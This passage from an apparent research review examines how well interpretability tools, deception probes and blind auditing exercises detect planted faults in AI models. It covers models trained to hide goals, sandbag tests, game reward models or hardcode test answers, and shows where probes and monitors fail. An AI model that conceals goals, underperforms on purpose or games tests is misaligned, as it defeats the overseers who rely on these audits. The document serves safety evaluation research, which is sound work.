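In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages unlike the training examples. They compared a probe that used autoencoder components with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw internal values. The linear probe performed better and took little compute to run. Because of this result and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders.

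Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Averaged across datasets, autoencoder probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear method, in every regime they tested. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their summary of this work, describes the results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. It also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about, which fits the later results with random components.

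The comparison may have been unfair to autoencoders. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a probe that works better on unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts, not whether autoencoders find those concepts. The DeepMind side accepted in reply that the probing test was only one reason for the team's change of mind, but argued that if the autoencoder had found the right concepts, its probe should at least have come close. The large gap suggested that it hadn't found them.

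Another commenter pointed out that researchers had started with a human definition of harmful intent and trained both probes to match it. A linear probe is well suited to that task, while an autoencoder loses some information when it rebuilds the internal values. The model may use a slightly different concept of harmful intent. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would compare how well each method predicts what the model does next, such as whether it refuses a request.

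That proposal is closer to what a deployment decision requires. The company with the invoice agent needs to know whether a component predicts that the agent will pay a fraudulent invoice, more than whether it matches someone's definition of fraud. Until such tests favour autoencoders, a linear probe is the better choice for monitoring a property that someone can name and label. Autoencoders may still help people find problems that nobody had thought to label.

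### Misleading cues that nobody suspects

An auditor often doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether an explanation would alert someone to a fault they don't suspect. In their example, an engineer receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's text tag in the image.

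The researchers planted misleading cues in the training data for three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. The cues were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared with only one class. They then added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if the cue changed its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

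On the study's scale for the similarity of saliency maps, 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65–0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could often confirm that the model relied on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

False alarms were a large problem. The researchers also gave tagged images to sound models, which ignored the tag, and compared the resulting maps with the same ideal map. These maps scored 0.46–0.61 for hand X-rays and 0.73–0.81 for dog photographs, compared with 0.71–0.88 for the faulty model on the dog photographs. A reader who treated a highlighted tag as an alarm would have raised the alarm for both sound and faulty models, so it would barely have changed the odds of a fault.

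The results for an unsuspected cue are harder to interpret. The researchers compared maps from the faulty and sound models on images without the tag. For hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps that differed between the models, with a similarity of only 0.35–0.39. The researchers still concluded that the methods would not reveal the fault. The scores alone don't establish this, but it seems right for the engineer in their example. She has no sound model to compare hers with, and an unusual map of an untagged image doesn't indicate that the model relies on a tag.

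TCAV, which measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user supplies, did better. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. But when nobody supplied the misleading cue as a concept, its results for the faulty model looked much like those for the sound one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation method on unknown cues, and argues that some of these methods may work. Autoencoders could also be useful because nobody has to name a cue in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues found them promising for identifying misleading cues, but simpler methods achieved similar results. An auditor may therefore find some unsuspected cues, but this is not evidence that the auditor would find most of them.

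### What people decide after reading explanations

Demonstrations of explanation methods often show a researcher spotting an obvious flaw, such as a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. User studies have been less encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite several in which practitioners or researchers struggled to identify misleading cues, including those by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and by Alqaraawi and colleagues. They also cite a large study of image tasks by Nguyen and colleagues, in which feature attributions helped users no more than showing them the most similar training images.

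The 2022 study included its own experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They examined dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues and told the others nothing. Participants saw a SmoothGrad saliency map, TCAV scores, the most influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. Their median ratings were:

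| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious. Without a warning, participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. Those who saw any kind of explanation gave it a 3, which is the middle of the scale and not a clear rejection. Participants who saw training examples gave the same median rating to sound and faulty models, which suggests they were cautious in general rather than able to tell the two apart. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model.

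This was one task with photographs, and participants had nothing to lose by approving a bad classifier. Adebayo and colleagues also say it's unclear whether their findings apply to time series, which trading bots use. A trader may know the market much better than the participants knew dog breeds, but can't see a wrong timestamp on a price the way anyone can see stripes across a photograph.

Orgad and colleagues, who argue for actionable interpretability, cite a 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues as evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. They want researchers to measure whether users make better decisions, work faster or rely on a system more appropriately. Asking whether users like an explanation is a weaker test. In one study that Orgad and colleagues describe, participants valued a dashboard showing what a chatbot had inferred about them because it helped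 them identify biased behaviour. That result is promising, but it does not measure how many biased models participants would have stopped.

A better result came from a 2024 competition in which people used interpretability tools to find backdoors, hidden triggers that researchers had planted in image classifiers. Orgad and colleagues report that human detection rates reached 49%, well above the rates for methods that analyse the model on existing data. But 49% would be a weak sensitivity for a deployment audit. With the 10% false-alarm rate used earlier, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault only from the assumed 10% to 5.9%.

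### Explanations tied to a specific check

One reply to these studies is that a general question such as "does this model look reliable?" is too broad for an explanation to answer. Explanations may help more when the reader is checking for a particular fault and knows what decision depends on the answer. The TCAV results and the findings on known cues support this view. Orgad and colleagues similarly want researchers to state who should act on a finding and what that person should do.

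For feature attribution, the advice in the 2022 study is to use inputs that contain the suspected cue and to explain the output that the cue would favour. For example, an auditor might suspect that the invoice agent releases any payment whose email says "approved by the finance director". The auditor should then examine emails that contain the phrase and ask what contributed to the decision to pay. A review of several thousand ordinary invoices could miss the problem.

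But the auditor could also add the phrase to emails about doubtful invoices and see whether the agent pays. Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of test, which requires no explanation of the model, to decide which of their models were faulty. Once someone has named the cue and can add or remove it, a black-box experiment is usually the more direct check, which weakens the case for explanations in these situations.

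Explanations have a clearer advantage when nobody can construct such inputs. Marks argues that most of the value of interpretability may lie there, and he attributes only about 35% of it to finding problems that nobody expected. One of his examples is a model that gives the answer a person believes to be correct instead of the one its own information supports. Data that separates the two may be hard to collect if people can't tell which answers are right. Another commenter doubted that this difficulty would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating the data as they would into interpretability. This objection seems strong for invoices and trades, where firms can usually simulate awkward cases, but it is weaker for tasks on which no one can reliably judge the output.

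All of this assumes that the person supplying the explanation wants it to be accurate. Huang, an actuarial researcher, and Hooker, a statistician, warn that people can make a model's explanations look neutral while its decisions stay almost the same. Explanations from a vendor, or from a team that wants its product approved, therefore need an independent check. Huang and Hooker recommend examining the model's outputs for defined groups of real customers, which a firm can do even if the vendor refuses access to the model's internals.

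### Five tiers of evidence for an interpretation method

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a framework called TRUST that grades interpretation methods on five tiers. It combines tests of whether an explanation matches the model with tests of whether people can use it. Later tiers demand progressively stronger independent evidence. Applied to the trading bot, they might require the following:

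| Tier | What the method must show | Example for the trading bot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The model predicts well, the explanation matches its internal logic, and the information is useful for a particular task | Accuracy in both calm and volatile markets, and attributions that predict the effect of changing an input |
| 2. Expert review | Independent experts can check the outputs efficiently, with safeguards against being persuaded by plausible stories | Outside traders judge real explanations mixed with random ones, without knowing which are which |
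| 3. Shared meaning | Similar inputs get similar explanations, and different readers understand the terms in the same way | Two nearly identical orders get the same explanation, and a trader and a regulator agree on what "bias" means |
| 4. Transfer | The method works across dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers, and its limits are clear | Tests on other markets and on bots with planted faults |
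| 5. Prospective validation | The explanation leads to an action or prediction that a new test in the world confirms | Analysts predict how the bot will react to a new kind of event, and a supervised trial bears them out |

Tier 2 addresses the problem that a convincing explanation may be wrong. If the outside traders approve random explanations as readily as real ones, their approval is worthless as evidence. Randomisation tests on saliency maps apply a similar check to explanation methods rather than to people.

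Sanchez and Yu grade four methods, all of which Yu helped to develop, so their grades are not independent. None of the methods fully satisfies every tier. The highest-rated is iterative random forest, a method for finding interactions between variables in biological data, which they rate as robust on tiers 1, 3 and 5 and partial on the other two. Two methods for explaining language models, CD-T and SPEX, satisfy no tier fully and do not address tier 5. Expert urologists reviewed the words that CD-T identified as behind a model's cancer scores, which helped them distinguish better models from worse ones. This supports using CD-T for that specific check, but Sanchez and Yu question whether clinicians can consistently connect the internal components it identifies with medical reasoning.

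The evidence for the top grade is also weaker than the label "robust" suggests. In fruit flies, published experiments supported 80% of 20 interactions that the random forest method had prioritised, but those experiments already existed, so they did not test the method's predictions prospectively. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of five suggested genes and gene interactions. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 34%, using the same kind of 95% lower bound that applies to planted faults.

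Sanchez and Yu write that moving to real-world experiments, tier 5 of the framework, carries a "strong implicit endorsement for deployment", and they describe methods that satisfy all five tiers as the necessary foundation for deploying AI systems safely. By that standard, none of the four methods could yet support unsupervised deployment. Evidence from the first three tiers may be enough for an explanation that helps a trader who still approves every order, since the trader can reject a bad order even if the explanation is wrong.

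Tier 5 needs some adaptation before it can support removing that trader. Confirmed gene interactions show that a model learned something true about biology, but the model can still have a hidden fault. The prospective test for the bot should examine the bot's own behaviour, especially in conditions where a fault would be costly. Tier 4 matters at least as much, because controlled tests with known answers belong there. The framework sets no minimum sensitivity for those tests, so a method could reach tier 5 without anyone knowing how likely it is to miss a serious fault.

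## Audits of language models with deliberately planted faults

Language models with known serious faults are scarce, so researchers who want to measure an audit's sensitivity make their own. They call these models "model organisms", after the laboratory animals that biologists study.

A complete exercise has five steps:

1. One team trains faults into some models and checks that those models really show them.
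2. It also prepares sound models, ideally with harmless oddities that could mislead an auditor.
3. Auditors from a second team, who don't know which models are faulty, receive all of them, with a fixed level of access and a time limit.
4. They report which models they believe are faulty, and why.
5. A referee compares their verdicts with the truth to estimate the audit's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

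A deployment decision needs these two rates. Randomisation tests and user studies don't cover a whole investigation, in which auditors choose what to test, combine several tools and reach a verdict. Developers also audit models before releasing them, but nobody can score those audits because nobody knows the right answers.

### Human auditors

Several later exercises build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the goal of pleasing the reward model, the automated scorer that grades a model's answers during training, and trained Haiku to refuse to admit this. Four human teams then searched for the goal without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. The planted goal seems to have been more than a memorised habit. Cooney,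 Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rate the evidence for it among the strongest in the literature, because the goal extended to biases of the scorer that the researchers had held out of training.

Three of the four teams found the planted fault, a rate of 75%. All four examined the same model, so this rate estimates how often a team finds that one fault, not how sensitive audits are to faults in general. Its 95% lower bound is only about 25%. The exercise also included no sound models designed to tempt the auditors into false alarms.

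The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, included such models in a later exercise. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a search for models that deliberately perform worse on tests than they could. The auditors received two faulty models and three sound ones. In phase one they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. In phase two they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers to see whether their scores jumped. They gave these probabilities that each model was faulty:

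| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Faulty | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Faulty | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the auditors flagged Oak, one of the two faulty models, but they also flagged all three sound ones. They missed the other faulty model, Cedar, and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, since they were most suspicious of its results on a reasoning test where it was performing normally. In phase two, they flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, one of the sound models, but they no longer flagged Oak.

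Many of the false alarms came from harmless habits that the first team had trained into some models, such as overusing double negatives. The deception probes correctly identified one faulty model, but they also responded to these habits, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

In phase one, the auditors flagged half of the faulty models and all of the sound ones. Five models are far too few to conclude from this that an alarm is evidence of soundness, and Taylor and colleagues say that the exercise cannot provide quantitative detection rates. But even with the equivalent of four working weeks, the auditors were confidently wrong about both faulty and sound models. A firm should ask for an auditor's record on known cases and give little weight to how sure the auditor sounds.

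### An automated auditor with different tools

Auditing exercises with people are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. AuditBench uses a language model agent as the auditor instead, so it can run the same audit many times with different tools. Its faulty models cover 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then used a weaker and a stronger method to train separate copies of each version not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

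The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. Some of the average success rates were:

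| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Varied text for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the target write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the target's answer must start with | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
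| Steering the target towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write many different inputs. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone.

White-box tools helped with only some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate values into the words they would produce, gave much benefit on average for any type of model.

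Interpretability tools did help in particular cases. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about specific AI regulations. With chat alone, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator noticed components related to AI governance, asked the model about policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal values in words, and in 15 with the best black-box tools.

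The method used to plant the faults affected the investigator's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. With the best tool, it found over 80% of behaviours in models trained on documents, which implies that it found only about 31% in models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest type, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

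AuditBench can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because all of its models are faulty and the investigator always makes ten guesses. A company that received ten guesses about its invoice agent would still have to check whether any of them was true. If an audit had a 10% false-alarm rate and 58% were its sensitivity, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to 4.9%. With a sensitivity of 22%, the chance would fall only to 8.8%.

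### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful evidence when tested separately but did not improve the investigator's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The investigator often made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. When it could choose how the target's answer began, it often picked words that the target would probably have written anyway.

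Other tools distracted the investigator. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its effort on those false leads. When it had summaries from Petri, it questioned the model roughly a third as often as without them, and missed behaviours that it would normally have found by chatting.

The investigator also struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found components for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and did not check whether the model was cheating on the tests.

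A stronger investigator might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, a vendor's evidence that a tool can detect faults isn't evidence that an audit using it will. The firm needs to know how often the whole audit succeeds, including the interpretation of the tool's output.

### Deception probes at a fixed false-alarm rate

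Researchers can test a deception probe on thousands of responses without running a full audit. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Apollo set a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

Cooney and colleagues at AISI could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%. If these were rates for whole models, and the chance of a fault were again 10% before the test, a clean result would lower that chance to 2.9%, compared with 0.4% using the published figure. The invoice agent needs a chance below 1%, so this correction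 would reverse the decision.

Many studies report a different measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs in which the agent had made such claims when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

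An audit's sensitivity also differs from the detection rate for single responses, because an auditor can check many responses from the same model. Suppose a probe catches 19% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. If a faulty model lies in all 100 of its answers, the probe will flag about 19 of them, compared with about one for a sound model, so the auditor can easily distinguish the two. If the invoice agent lies in only one message out of 1,000, the probe will flag about ten of those 1,000 whether or not the agent is faulty. Checking more responses also doesn't help if the probe misses a whole category of lies.

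### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained with seven types of hidden behaviour, such as fabricating citations or concealing a belief about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, which is 0.5 for guessing. The Apollo probe's median score fell from 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell to 0.52 on lies that they were trained to tell. If the probe still flagged 1% of honest answers, a score of 0.52 would mean that it caught about 5% of the lies.

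The score of a second probe, which examines the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. This probe still did well when a prompt, rather than training, produced one of the hidden behaviours, so the training probably made those lies harder to detect. The Apollo probe did badly on the prompted version too, which suggests part of its problem was the unfamiliar subject matter. A language model that read the target's written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

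In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and let the more complex probes combine information from many layers and tokens. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last, which may not have believed that it had the hidden goal. But the probes did no better overall than a simple baseline, which compared how likely the model was to admit having lied with how likely it was to deny it. The median AUROC was 0.913 for the baseline and 0.908 for the main probe, so reading the model's internal values added little on this test.

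Hollinsworth and colleagues' eighth model promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and behaved normally with free users. When it denied this goal to enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies with a 2% false-alarm rate. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model may not hold the goal with free users, in which case there would be no lie to detect.

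These two results could lead an auditor to opposite decisions. If the rates applied to whole models, a clean result in the enterprise setting would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to about 0.7%, while a clean result in the free setting would leave it at 10%. The auditor wouldn't know which setting mattered. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that this currently limits the use of probes in ambitious pre-deployment audits. They make a stronger case for monitoring a system while it runs, because the probe is then applied in the situation where any harm occurs. In one set of simulated agent tasks, their best probe detected sabotage with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that used only the agent's actions.

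Probes often fail on new data because they have learned cues that happened to accompany lies in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, but a probe could do this by recognising the character's instructions. When both kinds of answer followed the same instructions, the AUROC of an Apollo-style probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and that of the "did you lie?" probe from 0.90 to 0.33. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

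Every earlier probe also failed at least one of three further tests for misleading cues. In one, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it, and most of the probes classified the false answer as honest. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other cues researchers have found, including negation, writing style and how probable the text is. An auditor's probe can therefore have the same kind of fault the auditor is looking for in the model. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data without the cues they had identified, and it scored 0.976 on the answers with shared instructions. However, they designed both the probe and the tests, and they expect that other misleading cues remain.

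Researchers disagree about whether more varied training data will make lie detectors work on new kinds of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving up to about 153,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models as lie detectors on about 5,000 examples per training set. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they had seen in training but 0.70–0.75 on other types, and combining datasets did not help. The studies differ in scale and method, so both results could be right. For now, it is safer for a firm to assume that a detector will do worse on a new kind of lie than its published score suggests.

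### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But Taylor and colleagues warn that faults a team trains in directly may be harder to detect than faults that arise by accident.

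There is evidence that the planting method can bias audit results in both directions. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that followed hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had also damaged the models, whose chat quality was 86% of the original model's and whose written reasoning scored only 47% on a measure of how natural it looked. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them, which made the audit harder for reasons unrelated to hidden faults.

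Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most at finding the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that damaged models can make a tool look worse than it would on a working product. In another set of models, training on documents left traces in the internal values that pointed to the planted behaviour, which would make a tool look better.

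The researchers propose reducing the damage by blending the altered model with the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

where W₀ is the original model's weights, W₁ is the weights after planting, and q sets how much of the change to keep. A small q gives a more natural model with a weaker fault. They also planted more realistic faults, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and again found that an automated auditor's success varied with how natural the models were.

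*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, between lies that researchers requested and lies that models told without being instructed to. On a mixture of the two, the lie detector had an AUROC of 0.98 for the larger model. It identified the requested lies almost perfectly but could barely distinguish the spontaneous ones from truthful answers. A requested lie differs from a fault that researchers have trained in, but the result is a strong reason not to assume that success on artificial cases carries over to natural ones.

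Some planted faults may be mislabeled. A model that has learned to say something false is lying only if it believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A lie detector that does not flag such a model may therefore be correct. Lies that were not planted are no easier to label, and Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels for such lies after a second check.

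Nobody knows which way of planting a fault best imitates a real one. In AuditBench, the average success rate of audits ranges from 22% to 51% depending on how the fault was planted. A firm with no evidence about how faults would arise in its own system should plan around the lower figure.

### Auditors who expect a fault, and the small number of faults

Auditors in these exercises know that a fault is likely. The investigator in AuditBench is told to find a planted behaviour, so never has to decide whether there is one. AISI's auditors knew that some models might be underperforming, and in phase one they flagged four out of five. People who expect a fault search harder and accept weaker evidence, which tends to raise both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. By contrast, an auditor who has approved the last twenty invoice agents may stop looking sooner.

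Auditors in these exercises also know roughly what to look for. AISI's auditors searched only for deliberate underperformance. An audit of the invoice agent would also have to cover ordinary mistakes, such as treating a changed bank account as routine.

Researchers have tried few distinct faults. Marks and colleagues planted one, Cooney and colleagues planted seven, and AuditBench has 14. AuditBench's 56 models include four versions of each behaviour, so they can't supply the 36 independent catches that the invoice agent's audit needs. Catching all 14 behaviours would show only that the audit's sensitivity is at least about 81%, and the agent needs 92%.

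None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours concerns payments. The company could get more relevant evidence by asking the vendor to plant payment faults in copies of the agent, such as releasing any invoice that mentions a director's approval. Most of the copies should be sound, and the auditors shouldn't know how many are faulty or what kinds of fault to expect. This would measure how often the auditors miss a fault and how often they report one in a sound copy, on the system that the company wants to deploy and under conditions closer to a real audit. It would be expensive, and it wouldn't cover faults that nobody had thought to plant.

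## What a bias finding says about the rest of the system

Suppose an audit finds that the invoice agent holds back payments to small foreign suppliers more often than their records warrant. The company repairs this bias and wants to know whether the agent can now pay invoices without the clerk. The finding affects estimates of how likely the agent is to have this bias, how likely it is to have another serious fault, and how well the audit finds faults. Confirming the bias raises the first estimate and a successful repair lowers it, but the repair doesn't return the other two to what they were before the finding.

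### One bias as evidence of other faults

A bias can be evidence of other faults because the same people, data and training process produced the whole system. Assume that 70% of systems like this one come from a careful development process and 30% from a careless one. The audit finds a bias in 20% of the careful group and 60% of the careless group. Another serious fault exists in 5% of the careful group and 30% of the careless group. For 1,000 systems, this gives:

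| | Careful process | Careless process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Audit finds a bias | 140 | 180 | 320 |
| Bias found, and another serious fault exists | 7 | 54 | 61 |
| Audit finds no bias | 560 | 120 | 680 |
| No bias found, but another serious fault exists | 28 | 36 | 64 |

Before the audit, the chance of another serious fault is 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%. Finding a bias raises it to 61 in 320, or about 19%, and finding none lowers it to 64 in 680, or about 9%. Repairing the bias removes that fault, but the chance that the system came from a careless process is still 56%, up from 30% before the audit, so the chance of another serious fault stays at about 19%.

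This rise can reverse a decision. Deploying the capped trading bot was worthwhile on average if the chance of a fault was below about 17% (odds of 1/5). A 12.5% chance is low enough, but 19% is too high, so the firm would need further evidence even after a perfect repair. A clean result from a separate audit for other faults, with the 70% sensitivity and 10% false-alarm rate used earlier, would lower the chance to about 7%.

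The calculation assumes that, within each kind of process, the bias finding and the other fault are independent. This would be wrong if both came from one source, such as a supplier database full of incorrect country codes. If, within each kind of process, another fault were twice as likely in systems with a bias finding as in those without one, the finding would raise the chance of another fault to about 25%. If the two were independent and the company knew the vendor's process was careful, the chance would be 5% with or without the finding, so the vendor's data checks and test records may be more informative than the bias.

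How much a bias finding should raise the estimated chance of another fault depends mostly on how much more often the audit finds a bias in carelessly made systems than in carefully made ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found unexplained influences on decisions in all seven language models tested, which came from several leading developers. If an audit found such a bias in 80% of carefully made systems and 95% of carelessly made ones, a finding would raise the chance of another fault only from 12.5% to about 13%. A bias that nearly every model has is worth repairing, but it is weak evidence about how carefully a model was made.

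### What the finding shows about the audit

Finding a real bias is also evidence that the audit works. Suppose the company initially thought the audit was equally likely to catch 80% of faults or 30% of them, so its average estimate was 55%. Finding a confirmed bias raises that average to 66%. If the audit had missed the bias and a supplier's complaint had exposed it, the average would have fallen to 41%.

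Who found the bias affects how reassuring it is that the audit found nothing else. Assuming a 10% false-alarm rate, the 19% chance of another fault falls to about 8% if the audit found the bias but no other fault. It falls only to about 13% if the audit found nothing and a supplier exposed the bias.

Both figures assume that other faults are as easy to find as this one. That is optimistic, because comparing payments across groups of suppliers can reveal unequal treatment but would probably miss an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email. The company should raise its estimate of the audit's sensitivity mainly for faults like this one.

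### A biased system that never used race

A report that a model does not rely on race, gender or another protected attribute is weak evidence that its decisions are fair. Developers can remove the attribute from the inputs, and feature attribution will then give it no score whether the model is fair or not. Other inputs may still carry the same information. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus give the example of parole decisions. Removing ethnic origin from the inputs still leaves the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing.

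The training target can also be unfair. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used insurance claims data, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, and its developers had excluded race. It was meant to identify patients with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict the cost of care.

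The researchers compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. A score R is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome. For costs, this was roughly true. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. For health, it was false. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

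The two results differ because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolment without the gap in health, Black patients' share of those above the automatic threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

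An accurate explanation of this algorithm could have listed diagnoses, medications and past costs, all of which a doctor would find sensible. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would also have accepted cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model. The researchers exposed the problem because they had data on an outcome the algorithm did not predict. The investment firm should be equally careful about its bot's target. A bot trained to predict the price one minute ahead may do so accurately, for good reasons, and still lose money after trading costs.

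Human review did little to correct the algorithm. Doctors saw the scores and records of patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band would have raised the share to 26.9%. A clerk who sees only what the invoice agent presents may be no better at noticing that the agent has the wrong target.

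### Biases that written reasoning leaves out

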